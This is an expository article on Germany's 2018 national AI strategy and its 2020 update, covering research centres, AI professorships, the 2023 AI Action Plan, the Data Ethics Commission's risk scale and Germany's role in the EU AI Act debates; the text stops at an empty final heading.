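# Germany's national AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update

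## What the government decided in 2018 and 2020

Germany's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a federal programme of research funding, business support and planned legal changes. Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018 under the label "AI made in Germany" and pledged about €3 billion for it up to 2025. The cabinet revised it in December 2020, after the governing coalition had raised the sum to €5 billion. The founding document, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), or AI Strategy, is a framework for the ministries and has no legal force of its own. The ministries still had to obtain a new statute, or the agreement of Germany's sixteen states (the Länder), for any measure that required it.

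### Why Berlin acted

By the spring of 2018, Germany was late in producing a national AI plan. Canada and China had published theirs in 2017, and the Chinese leadership aimed to draw level with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. In March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron announced €1.5 billion for France, the German weekly Jungle World reported. The broadcaster DW listed seven countries that critics placed ahead of Germany, including Israel, Canada and Japan, though the ranking came from a study on Medium and is weak evidence. Merkel too told journalists, when she presented the AI Strategy, that Germany "cannot claim to be among the world leaders" in the field, according to *Germany Commits €3 Billion to AI*, a notice from DWIH New York, the German research and innovation office in the city.

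Chancellor Angela Merkel had been worried for some time. On 29 May 2018 she invited 20 experts from business and science to the Chancellery and, the Berlin Policy Journal reported, had several ministers sit in so that they would hear the warnings too. She had just returned from China, where she had spent a day visiting technology companies in Shenzhen. In *Germany's falling behind on tech, and Merkel knows it*, Delcker (2018) quotes a participant who recalled her saying she was "used to bad news". In a video podcast that the German Federal Government published the same year, she gave two reasons for having a strategy: to keep good researchers in the country and to bring them together with companies in regional clusters.

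The AI Strategy itself is more optimistic. In it, the government called Germany "extremely well positioned" in many areas of AI. The two assessments are consistent if one separates research, where Germany had a long tradition and many publications, from commercial use, where it had achieved little. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) disputed even the strength in research. In *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that German research policy had reacted too slowly to machine learning and that the country had become a straggler. Dietmar Harhoff directs a Max Planck institute for innovation research, and Stefan Heumann helped to run Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Berlin think tank that published the paper.

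Harhoff and colleagues reported that the federal government had spent about €500 million on AI research over thirty years. They put the planned rate for 2018 to 2021 at roughly €27 million a year, enough to pay about 335 researchers. The true total was higher, because these figures leave out spending by the Länder and the German Research Foundation, and general technology programmes in which nobody had counted the AI share separately. They still thought it safe to conclude that the German government was spending less than Britain or France.

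### The case for an ecosystem

Harhoff and colleagues advised Germany, a latecomer, against building its strategy around deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, although its recent successes made it the obvious choice in 2018. Hardly anyone in research policy had foreseen the rise of deep learning, which had to wait for mass data and then for graphics processors, and nobody could say which method would lead in five or ten years. A government that picks one technology is therefore likely to pick late or wrongly. Harhoff and colleagues wanted the government to fund what they called an AI ecosystem, the conditions under which any promising method could grow: trained people, usable data, computing power, venture capital, and close ties between universities, start-ups and established firms.

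An earlier German version, *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, had appeared in May, two months before the government set out its own plans. In it, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) complained that the German debate centred on regulation, ethics and research grants.

The weakness of an ecosystem policy is that almost any spending fits it. The outline had two safeguards against this. Research approaches would compete for money, and especially attractive ones would get enough funding to matter. Harhoff and colleagues also wanted to measure progress with milestones and indicators such as patents, papers accepted at the leading conferences, venture capital, new firms, and above all Germany's ability to attract top researchers.

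The government took up the first half of this advice almost word for word. In the research chapter of the AI Strategy, the ministries wrote that reliable predictions about the field were impossible, so they would build a broad, dynamic ecosystem rather than concentrate on individual approaches. It is hard to tell whether they took the passage from the outline or had heard the same experts. The government did not adopt the indicators. It promised to monitor how many companies used AI but set no target.

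### From key points to cabinet decision

On 18 July 2018 the cabinet adopted a nine-page preliminary paper, the German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It built on the May hearing in the Chancellery and on recommendations that an expert forum on autonomous systems had published in March 2017. The paper already lists all twelve fields of action of the later strategy, along with a flat list of thirteen goals. It sets no numerical target and provides no new money, since the ministries were to finance everything from their own budgets.

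The ministries of economic affairs under Peter Altmaier, education and research under Anja Karliczek, and labour under Hubertus Heil drafted the strategy together. The labour ministry's involvement helps explain why a technology strategy devotes so much space to works councils, the elected staff bodies in German companies. Over the summer and autumn, the ministries ran an online consultation for national associations, institutions and companies, which received 109 comments by the government's count. The government also held six specialist forums alongside the consultation.

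Most respondents who commented on research liked the broad, decentralised approach. Respondents disagreed about regulation. Some feared that stricter rules would drive away investment, while others wanted rules against opaque automated decisions. The government promised to review existing law and change it "if necessary", which postponed the dispute. Civil society groups also objected to publicity campaigns that aimed only at public acceptance, and asked to take part in the decisions.

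Between July and November, the government added a budget and specific figures to the plan. Researchers, entrepreneurs and investors had already criticized the AI Strategy for too little vision and funding by the time the government presented it at its Digital Summit in Nuremberg in early December, according to Reuters' *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2018).

### Three goals, twelve fields, one kind of AI

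The German Federal Government set itself three goals and declared them equal in rank:

- to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so protect the country's competitiveness;
- to ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly and for the good of society;
- to embed AI in society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally, through public dialogue and active policy.

The strategy sets out fourteen more specific aims under these headings, seven of them under competitiveness. Additions since July include aims on the United Nations' sustainable development goals and on the freedom of culture and the media.

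The strategy groups its measures into twelve fields of action: research; innovation competitions and European clusters; transfer to business, especially the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies; start-ups; work and the labour market; training and skilled labour; public administration; data; the regulatory framework; technical standards; national and international networks; and dialogue with society. Responsibility for these fields was widely spread. Transfer to business mattered a good deal politically. AFP's *Merkel says German 'Mittelstand' mustn't get left behind in AI race* (2018) reports that Merkel conceded in Nuremberg that most Mittelstand companies were "perhaps not as far along as they should be" with digital technology.

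The definition of AI deserves more attention than it usually gets. The ministries distinguished "strong" AI, meaning systems that equal or exceed human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science and can improve themselves in doing so. They then limited the AI Strategy to the weak kind, in five technical areas:

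1. deduction systems, which derive statements by formal logic, for instance to prove that software is correct;
2. knowledge-based systems, which model the expertise of human specialists;
3. pattern analysis and recognition, including machine learning;
4. robotics and autonomous systems;
5. interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures.

This was a sensible boundary for industrial policy in 2018, because it matched what German laboratories did and what manufacturers could buy. But it left out any preparation for systems of human or greater ability. The AI Strategy plans research on explainable decisions, discrimination and attacks against AI systems, but not on how people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves. The subject was known in Berlin. Harhoff and colleagues had devoted part of a box in their outline to OpenAI and its work on artificial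 general intelligence, and had recommended the company's charter as a source of principles.

The two-way split had a second gap, which mattered sooner. A general-purpose language model can translate, write programs and draft letters without matching humans in everything, so it is neither "strong" in the ministries' sense nor a tool for one specific problem. Elsewhere, the text states that "humans will always be superior to technical systems" at such things as creativity and critical thinking, and its plans for education and training are based on that assumption.

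### What the government promised

Many of the measures begin with a commitment to "examine", "explore" or "consider" something. A smaller number are definite enough to check.

| Subject | Pledge in the AI Strategy | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Professorships | At least 100 additional AI chairs | No deadline |
| Research network | At least twelve centres and application hubs | Existing centres count towards the twelve |
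| Mittelstand | "AI trainers" contact at least 1,000 companies a year; at least 20 trainers visit companies in 2019 | A contact need not lead to any use of AI |
| Environment | 50 flagship applications for environment and climate | The aim is to start them; no deadline |
| Start-ups | A doubled 2019 budget for EXIST, the programme for university spin-offs | The programme is open to all technologies |
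| Venture capital | €200 million a year from the state bank KfW for venture capital and venture debt funds by 2020 | The money is open to all technologies |
| Work | A German AI observatory; amendments confirming works councils' rights when employers introduce AI | The amendments need a vote in parliament |
| Standards | A roadmap for AI standards with DIN, the German standards institute | No deadline |
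| Revision | A further development of the strategy at the beginning of 2020 | The revision came in December 2020 |

The figure of twelve covers both old and new research centres, along with hubs meant to pass research on to companies. DWIH New York, for example, misread it and announced the creation of twelve research centres. The pledges were for things a government can pay for or organise. Ministers could have kept all of them without bringing Germany any closer to the front rank in AI, which was the first of the three goals.

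The largest pledge was also the one the federal government was least able to deliver alone. Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Länder (states) run the schools and universities. The federal government can help pay for science and teaching of more than regional importance if the Länder agree. It can therefore offer money for a professorship, but a university governed by Land law has to create the post and fill it.

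Knowing this, the government promised new chairs in July only "within the scope allowed by the Basic Law", and in November it said it would explore an AI professorship programme with the Länder. The same limit applied to permanent funding for the research centres, for which the government planned to seek a long-term agreement. Its programme to equip schools with digital technology required an amendment to the Basic Law.

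### The 2020 Update

In December 2020 the cabinet adopted a revised strategy, the 2020 Update, which draws on seven further expert forums. In it the German Federal Government (2020) replaced the twelve fields with five priorities: minds (skilled people), research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. This was largely a regrouping, with start-ups, public administration, standards and much of the material on work moving under transfer and application, which became the longest list of measures. The government reaffirmed the 100 professorships and the network of twelve centres and hubs, and kept its definition of AI. The 2020 Update does not mention large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 that summer.

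Two findings explain the order of the priorities. Companies that used AI had struggled to hire. In 2019, 30 per cent of them had AI vacancies, and 43 per cent of those positions stayed empty. Also, only about six per cent of the companies that researchers had surveyed for the economics ministry used AI. Two years of the AI Strategy could hardly have changed that share much, but it showed that the transfer measures still had a long way to go.

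The 2020 update put new emphasis on the pandemic, sustainability, and European and international cooperation. In response to the pandemic, the government planned research on forecasting epidemics and on assistance systems for medical care. Its sustainability plans covered both AI's own resource consumption and its uses, and included a method for assessing AI's environmental impact, more efficient hardware, a hub for recycling, and a "Sustainable AI" brand. The government also backed GAIA-X, a project for a shared European data infrastructure, wanted to open the Franco-German research network to other European countries, and named France, Canada and Japan as preferred partners.

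The label also changed, from "AI made in Germany", which headed the summary in 2018, to "AI made in Europe", which the government in 2020 called the "master brand" for a European network. The 2018 strategy had already used the newer phrase in its chapter on regulation, and the older one survived as the name of a planned prize. Still, the change followed a real move towards European cooperation. Altmaier had called for such cooperation at the Nuremberg summit, arguing that Europe had to close the gap on the United States and China. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation, and the German government now described its task as supporting the law that the Commission was preparing.

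The 2020 Update ends with an annex listing close to ninety next steps, including supercomputers and a contact office in Silicon Valley. Thirty-seven concern transfer and application, and four concern society. Hardly any have a number or a date, so the 2018 targets remained the main way to check the government's progress.

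## Research centres, professorships and the 2023 Action Plan

The research part of the AI Strategy relied on the AI centres of excellence and the new professorships, and the federal government needed the Länder for both. It made quicker progress with the centres because it could enlarge groups it already funded. The Berlin centre, for example, grew out of two funding calls from 2013 and 2017, according to *BIFOLD*, a page by DLR Projektträger, an agency that manages research grants.

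### The six centres

Five of the six centres are based at universities. The sixth is the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit company that the state and industry run together. The science news service idw distributed profiles of all six in 2022, idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, in which the centres describe their own work:

- BIFOLD, at the Technical University of Berlin, combines machine learning with the management of very large data sets. Its researchers, then more than 70, try to cut the delays in data analysis and to make the results of learning systems explicable.
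- ScaDS.AI joins the Technical University of Dresden, Leipzig University and ten research institutes outside the universities. Its 17 research topics range from computer architecture for big data to responsible AI.
- The Lamarr Institute, in Dortmund, Bonn and Sankt Augustin, belongs to two universities and two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, which does applied research. It works on systems that learn from data but also use existing knowledge and context, and on ways to certify AI systems.
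- The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) brings together more than 50 research groups from the city's two large universities. They study the foundations of machine learning, computer vision and language, and applications in fields such as medicine and physics.
- The Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, develops new learning methods and studies causal inference, the attempt to work out from data what causes what.
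- DFKI dates from 1988 and is the closest to industry. In 2022 it had about 1,480 staff and 400 projects, and more than 100 companies had grown out of it. Its researchers favour hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with the explicit knowledge of experts.

In 2018 the government chose not to commit to a single AI method, so the research centres take different approaches. Munich and Tübingen concentrate on machine learning, while DFKI and the Lamarr Institute look for ways to give systems knowledge that they do not have to learn from data.

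### From project grants to permanent funding

Temporary federal project grants initially funded the five university centres. On 13 November 2020 the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where federal and Länder ministers agree on shared research funding, voted unanimously to make their funding permanent. According to GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), the federal government would pay up to €50 million a year in total, with a ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million for each centre, and the Land where a centre is based would match the federal share.

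Each centre had to pass a scientific review before switching to permanent funding. The ministers had planned the switch for 1 January 2022, but BIFOLD reported that it took place on 1 July, with €100 million a year for the five centres and a federal-state committee to oversee them. All five made the switch, which implies that all five passed the review. A review that no centre failed is weak evidence of how good they are by international standards. The centres no longer have to reapply for their basic funding every few years, which makes them the part of the research programme most likely to outlast the AI Strategy.

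DFKI had its own evaluation. According to idw, the reviewers received a detailed report and spent a full day on site, where more than 100 DFKI scientists presented finished work, live demonstrations and plans for the next seven years. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, called the feedback excellent.

### Twelve centres and a network with France

The government had promised at least twelve centres and application hubs. In December 2025, *Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still listed six. Adding the four AI service centres, which provide computing power and advice, and an application hub for plastic packaging would bring the total to eleven. The 2018 wording allows this broader count, but the evidence supports six research centres and a looser group of services around them.

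The network is also a light construction. Its members may not represent one another and have founded no joint company, DFKI explains.

The planned research network with France became a set of partnerships and joint projects. DFKI signed an agreement with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in 2020. The research ministry published a call for Franco-German AI projects in 2022, according to the government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024). Projects from a second funding round started in June 2023. The two countries did not build a common institute comparable to the German centres.

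### How 100 professorships became 150

Germany already had AI professors when the government pledged at least 100 additional AI professorships. Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), a paper by the digital industry's association, counted at least 200 at German universities in July 2020, so the pledge meant an increase of up to half.

The research ministry used several routes to add AI professorships. The Humboldt professorship for AI, which the ministry funds and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation awards, brings leading researchers from abroad. The tenure-track programme supports younger professors, who can earn a permanent post by passing an evaluation. The AI centres of excellence also created chairs. ScaDS.AI planned up to twelve, plus a Humboldt chair, and Tübingen planned eight. Further posts came from the Excellence Strategy, a federal-state competition for top university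 research, from German Research Foundation programmes, and from joint appointments with institutes outside the universities.

In November 2023 the government put the total at 150. Its reply to a parliamentary question from the conservative CDU/CSU, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), gives the ministry's costs for two of the routes, in millions of euros:

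| Route | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (forecast) | Average per chair and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humboldt professorships for AI | 0.12 | 1.57 | 4.12 | 8.73 | 12.47 | about 0.71 |
| AI chairs in the tenure-track programme | 0.29 | 1.58 | 5.30 | 7.36 | 9.49 | about 0.12 |

A Humboldt chair thus cost the ministry about six times as much as a tenure-track chair. Dividing the 2023 forecasts by these averages gives roughly 18 Humboldt chairs and 79 tenure-track chairs, together nearly two-thirds of the 150. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that the typical new AI professor was early in their career rather than a leading researcher from abroad.

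The ministry could not say what it had spent on the rest, because creating AI chairs was only one of several aims in the other programmes. This also makes it hard to check whether the chairs were "additional". The word could mean that a post would not exist without the AI Strategy, or only that a new AI post received some federal support, even if the university would have created it anyway. The government describes the chairs as created "with the support" of the ministry, which fits the second, weaker meaning.

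The Länder also had their own programmes. Bavaria alone planned to invest €600 million in 100 AI professorships, 22 of them in Munich in the first round, according to Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair. A Munich chair funded by both Bavaria and the federal government could be counted in both programmes. There is no proof that this happened, but nobody outside the ministry can rule it out without a list of the 150 posts and their funding.

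The total also does not subtract professors who have since left, because it counts chairs created. In August 2024 the CDU/CSU pointed out that the government had reached its target of 100 in May 2022 and asked what new target it had set. The government named none and repeated the figure of 150. In December 2025 the Greens asked how many German-trained AI experts had moved abroad, and the government replied that it had no data (Deutscher Bundestag, *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2025). It did report that universities filled 20 AI chairs through the Humboldt route between 2020 and 2024. These professorships cost about €45 million up to 2025, and the government expects to spend about €40 million more by 2031.

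The ministry also tried to secure younger researchers. It is spending about €25 million from 2021 to 2027 on three graduate schools, the Konrad Zuse Schools, which had supported 420 master's and doctoral students by the end of 2025. Another programme introduces researchers working abroad to German institutes. It had reached 537 people, at least 23 of whom later took a longer-term post in Germany.

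### The AI Action Plan

Research minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger presented a summary of her ministry's AI Action Plan on 23 August 2023 and published the full text in November. She described the plan as a set of new priorities within the remit of the ministry (BMBF), not as a new AI strategy. It came with an announcement of more than €1.6 billion for AI over the legislative term. The plan begins with OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which a million people signed up for within five days. Its opening chapter is titled "AI policy after the 'ChatGPT moment'".

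The plan has eleven fields of action in three groups. Four concern the foundations: research, new research topics, computing and data, and skills. Four concern the use of AI in business, health, science and society, and education. The last three are European and international cooperation, public dialogue, and regulation. The ministry counted 50 measures already running and promised at least 20 more. In the Bundestag, both the chairman of the research committee and the ministry's representative spoke of 50 measures, which left out the new ones.

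Unlike the AI Strategy, the Action Plan set goals measurable against other countries. Germany was to overtake Britain in AI publications, double its AI patents and draw level with Japan and South Korea. The AI research centres, funded with €61 million a year, were to become the leading institutions of their kind in Europe. The ministry set no dates for these goals, and Germany started from a modest position. According to the ministry, two of the 36 most important machine-learning systems of 2022 came from Germany, and only 15 per cent of German companies used AI.

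The plan's technical judgements have aged less well. The ministry wrote that generative systems such as ChatGPT relied heavily on statistics and did not use "genuine" AI methods. It listed weakness in mathematics and logic among the "systematic limits" of large models, which have since become far better at both. It wanted hybrid systems to become a focus of German research. This suited the strengths of DFKI and the Lamarr Institute, and hybrids may still prove valuable in particular uses, but the preference for them led the ministry to underrate the technology that had prompted the plan.

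### What was new in the plan

In August 2023 journalists reported that the ministry would create 150 new AI chairs or university laboratories under the Action Plan. The CDU/CSU understood the announcement the same way, because the ministry's summary listed 150 additional professorships under new measures. Its members asked where the new chairs would be, when they would open and which budget would pay for them. The government answered on 6 November that all 150 already existed and that the ministry had helped create them since the AI Strategy began.

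The plan's full text lists the 150 chairs among existing measures that the ministry wanted to use and strengthen. Although the announcement highlighted the figure of 150, it created no new chairs by the government's own account. A map in the plan shows the chairs at 48 universities, many of which have only one or two.

Much of the computing programme was even older. The federal government and three Länder were buying the next supercomputers through a project that runs from 2017 to 2027, and the government said it needed no new approvals for 2024. Two other items, a research network on AI inspired by neurobiology and a training programme for digital health research, had no budget or start date in November 2023. The plan did contain some new money. In September 2023 the ministry had opened one funding line for flexible, resilient and efficient machine-learning models and another for junior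 research groups led by women.

### The debate in the research committee

The Bundestag's research committee discussed the plan on 29 November 2023 without hearing from outside experts. The verbatim record, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), lists as speakers only members of parliament and Mario Brandenburg, the state secretary who represented the ministry.

Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called the government's series of action plans "a simulation of government work". He quoted a headline from the news service Research.Table calling the plan a list of old projects, and said that the only new thing he had heard was a funding line for generative AI. He wanted computing capacity for start-ups and the Mittelstand, less restrictive data protection, and state purchases of AI products from young companies. He credited the encouraging news to private investors, not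 the government, and cited the Schwarz Group, a retail company that was investing €2 billion in AI in Heilbronn.

Marc Jongen of the far-right AfD cited the German AI Association's complaint that Germany still had no cross-ministry response to the new AI systems. Without one, he said, the plan would remain piecemeal. Petra Sitte of the Left Party said that because the EU's planned AI law would exempt research, companies might avoid its rules by developing systems jointly with universities. She also asked how other scientists could check results that depended on opaque models.

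Brandenburg defended the plan as a quick way to close gaps that the ministry could close alone. He agreed with Jarzombek that the state should act as a customer. He said that existing computing capacity was badly distributed and that the ministry wanted to open it to start-ups for pre-commercial work, within EU state aid rules. He told Sitte that a considerable share of the ministry's funding went to explainable AI, but on the research exemption he preferred to wait for the final text of the law. He also said that the plan had raised the number of chairs from the original 100 to 150, although the ministry had stated in writing three weeks earlier that the 150 already existed.

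The governing parties responded more favourably. Holger Mann of the Social Democrats welcomed the chairs and junior groups. He supported training researchers at home, saying that universities were finding it hard to recruit abroad because the supply of people was running out. Anna Christmann of the Greens urged the ministry to keep supporting basic research while it pursued commercial use.

Jarzombek was mostly right that the plan contained little that was new. The professorships, the research centres and the main computers all came from earlier decisions. The plan did include some new funding lines, so his criticism went too far, but these were small compared with the rest of the programme.

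### Computing power and the centres in 2026

The AI Action Plan mentions a proposal by outside researchers for a public computing centre with at least 100,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train large models. The ministry did not take it up, relying instead on supercomputers for science in general and on easier access to them.

The most important of these is JUPITER at the Jülich research centre, the first European computer designed for exascale performance, or at least a billion billion calculations per second. In 2023 the government expected it to start work in the last quarter of 2024, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz did not inaugurate it until September 2025. Its successors in Munich and Stuttgart were due in 2026 and 2027. By December 2025 the government was also planning two "AI factories" at Jülich and Stuttgart, centres that give researchers and companies computing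 time for AI.

The AI service centres are much smaller. Since 2022 the ministry has funded four of them, mostly at universities, to offer researchers and companies computing power and help in using it. Each received an average of €4.37 million a year, according to Stifterverband (2025), an association of companies and foundations that supports higher education. Together that is about €17.5 million a year, a small sum for a service meant to reach the whole country. The ministry planned to move the centres from construction to regular operation in a second phase from 2025. Their funding after that phase is uncertain, and Stifterverband has proposed a separate €1 billion fund for AI in higher education from 2026 to 2030.

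The AI centres of excellence are still active, but most of the evidence for 2026 comes from their own announcements and cannot show whether they lead Europe. In April MCML (2026) presented projects from across the network, ranging from basic research to practical applications. In July the Tübingen AI Center appointed the machine-learning researcher Philipp Hennig as a director alongside Matthias Bethge. Outside the six centres, the Excellence Strategy has funded another large project since January 2026, a seven-year research cluster on "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence" at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

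## The ethical aims and what came of them

Some of the research centres work on making AI explainable and certifiable. The government hoped these qualities would also help sell German AI. The German Federal Government (2018) wrote in a preliminary paper in July 2018 that it wanted "AI made in Germany" to become "a globally recognised quality mark", and it kept the phrase in the AI Strategy that November.

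### A moral claim and a commercial one

The label rests on a moral claim that AI should respect people's rights and serve the common good. The ministries tied this claim to the constitution and promised that AI would not undermine freedom of action, privacy or people's control over their own data. If the claim is right, it applies even when customers won't pay for these protections.

In 2018 the German Federal Government argued that the public would trust AI only if it was explainable and transparent, and that a lack of acceptance could slow AI's spread and deter investment. By this reasoning, a developer who can show how a system reaches its decisions should find more buyers. In the 2020 Update, the government wanted responsible development to become a "trademark" of AI made in Europe. It planned to support this with standards, accreditation, testing and market surveillance, which it called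 the backbone of the "Made in Germany" brand.

Competitiveness and responsible use conflict whenever a protection costs a supplier more than it brings in. For example, a duty to publish a risk assessment may help job applicants but deter companies from selling recruitment software. Because the government had declared the two aims equally important, ministers had no rule for choosing between them.

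### The Data Ethics Commission's scale of risk

On 18 July 2018, the day the cabinet adopted the preliminary paper, the government also set up the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body on data and algorithms, and gave it one year. Its members came from science, business, and consumer and data protection. The commission presented 75 recommendations on 23 October 2019 (Data Ethics Commission, 2019). It treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system and proposed rules for all such systems according to the harm they could do, because other software raises many of the same ethical and legal questions.

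The potential for harm depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on how much of the decision the machine takes over. A person may use the machine's calculation as one piece of information, may have little choice but to follow it, or may have no part in the decision. The assessment also covers the training data, the people involved and the setting, so the same software can have different levels of potential harm in different uses.

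| Level | Potential for harm | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules for products |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, transparency duties, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, constant supervision through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

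The non-profit AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas but found others "blurry", Fortune (2019) reported. It expected trouble sorting thousands of existing systems, several of which might fall between the levels. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, objected to the whole approach. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), it complained that the experts attributed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. It warned that over-regulation could defeat the AI Strategy's aim of getting more companies to use AI.

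The scale already addresses much of this complaint, because a drinks machine would presumably fall on level 1. IRDT (2021), a digital law institute in Trier, states in lecture slides on the proposal that most algorithmic systems need no regulation at all. Bitkom's worry is more convincing for the middle levels, where a company would have to work out its own level before it knew its duties.

The Data Ethics Commission wanted a binding EU regulation. It said regulation is "necessary, and cannot be replaced by ethical principles", especially where fundamental rights are at stake. It also warned that overly rigid laws could hold German companies back, and advised the government to examine self-regulation as a complement to state rules.

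### What the other instruments produced

The Bundestag had its own Study Commission on AI, which began work in September 2018 and delivered its final report in October 2020. Its influence is hard to trace. The government wrote that it had included relevant input from the commission in all fields of action of the 2020 Update, but this statement is too general to link any one measure to the report. The official summary, published by the Bundestag, expressed only the hope that the report would contribute to a broad debate on AI.

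The labour ministry set up the AI Observatory to study how AI affects work and society. In 2018 the government wanted to use the observatory's findings for guidelines on AI at work and to examine how companies' AI could be audited. By the end of 2020 the observatory had held a workshop on indicators and planned to publish the first ones in 2021. It does research and gives advice but is not responsible for supervising companies.

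The promise to works councils led to a binding law. They already had a say over technology that monitors employees' performance, and in 2018 the government promised to spell out their rights over AI. The Works Council Modernisation Act (*Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*) took effect in June 2021 and changed three things:

- An employer who plans to use AI in work processes must inform the works council in good time and consult it.
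- The works council's rights over guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing staff also apply when AI draws up the guidelines.
- When a works council has to assess AI, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, so it no longer has to prove the need.

The rule on experts went further than the 2018 text, which had only offered employers and works councils a way to agree on an expert. The law gives works councils no general veto over AI. In 2018 the ministries were also exploring a separate law on employees' data, and they were still considering it in the 2020 Update.

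The government kept its promise on technical standards within two years. DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE presented a roadmap at the 2020 Digital Summit that covered ethical questions as well as safety and robustness. Standards can have legal weight, since courts may presume that a company that follows them has met the required quality. But private companies do most of the work of writing them, as the government stressed.

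The round table of data protection authorities and business associations was supposed to produce joint guidelines for AI that complies with data protection law. It is unclear whether it did. The government had promised only to start 50 flagship applications for environment and climate, and the environment ministry created a funding programme for them. Judging whether the applications save energy or materials would require the assessment principles that the government promised along with them.

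### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed strict rules for high-risk applications. In its reply, *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the German Federal Government welcomed the White Paper as a way to use AI's potential and counter its risks.

vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) is the most detailed check on how much of the German experts' advice reached Brussels. vzbv, the federation of consumer organisations, had a seat on the Data Ethics Commission, so it was partly judging what became of its own proposals. It credited the government with asking for a more finely graded risk scale than the White Paper offered, supporting record-keeping duties, and wanting the European Commission to look for gaps in data protection law on scoring and profiling. It found the government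 as reserved as the European Commission about binding transparency towards consumers.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. vzbv compared the draft with the recommendations of 2019:

| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Draft AI Act, 2021 | Shortcoming according to vzbv |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels of risk, with bans at the top | Several risk classes, including bans and a high-risk class | Both lists too short; financial harm to consumers largely missing |
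| Labels from level 2 upwards, and wherever people could mistake a machine for a human | Labels for systems that interact with people, for emotion recognition and biometric sorting, and for deepfakes | No labels in other areas |
| Explanations of individual decisions in certain cases | No such duty | Too little transparency for consumers |
| A published risk assessment from level 2 upwards | Developers of high-risk systems inform operators and authorities | No duty to publish; wider social risks missing |
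| Records of data and models, and of program runs in sensitive uses | Record-keeping for high-risk systems | Many critical systems out of scope |

EU lawmakers later narrowed the gap in the final AI Act of 2024, which lets people affected by certain high-risk systems demand an explanation. It also requires public bodies and some companies to assess such systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them.

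It is plausible that the Data Ethics Commission influenced the Act's design, but nobody has shown how much. Its proposals and the Act have similar graded scales, with bans at the top. AlgorithmWatch had predicted in 2019 that the proposals would reach the European level, partly because the incoming president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was German. But the European Commission also had its own expert group, whose ethics guidelines of April 2019 preceded the German report and fed into the White Paper.

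### The dispute of November 2023

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament also wanted binding rules for foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers build applications on. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 20 November that Germany, France and Italy opposed this in a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal norms they considered untested.

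According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies could choose whether to sign up to the rules but would be bound by them once they did. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that developers would have to publish model cards, which are short documents explaining how a model works. There would be no penalties at first.

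The three governments argued that the risk lies in the use of AI and that the Act should therefore regulate applications, not the technology. A model that fails does less damage when drafting advertisements than when advising doctors. But a hospital cannot easily find or repair a fault that the developer built into the model, and every other application built on the model may inherit it. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted to assess both the development of a system and its use.

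A critic writing on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) blamed pressure from Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, two companies that developed such models. The critic wrote that the proposal amounted to a declaration of lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. The charge that ethics was replacing law fits this episode better than the AI Strategy as a whole, since the government had supported binding EU rules for other high-risk systems.

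Against the three governments' wishes, the final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European AI Office and national authorities enforce the law with penalties, as BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes. Developers can still use codes to show that they comply.

### Enforcement in Germany

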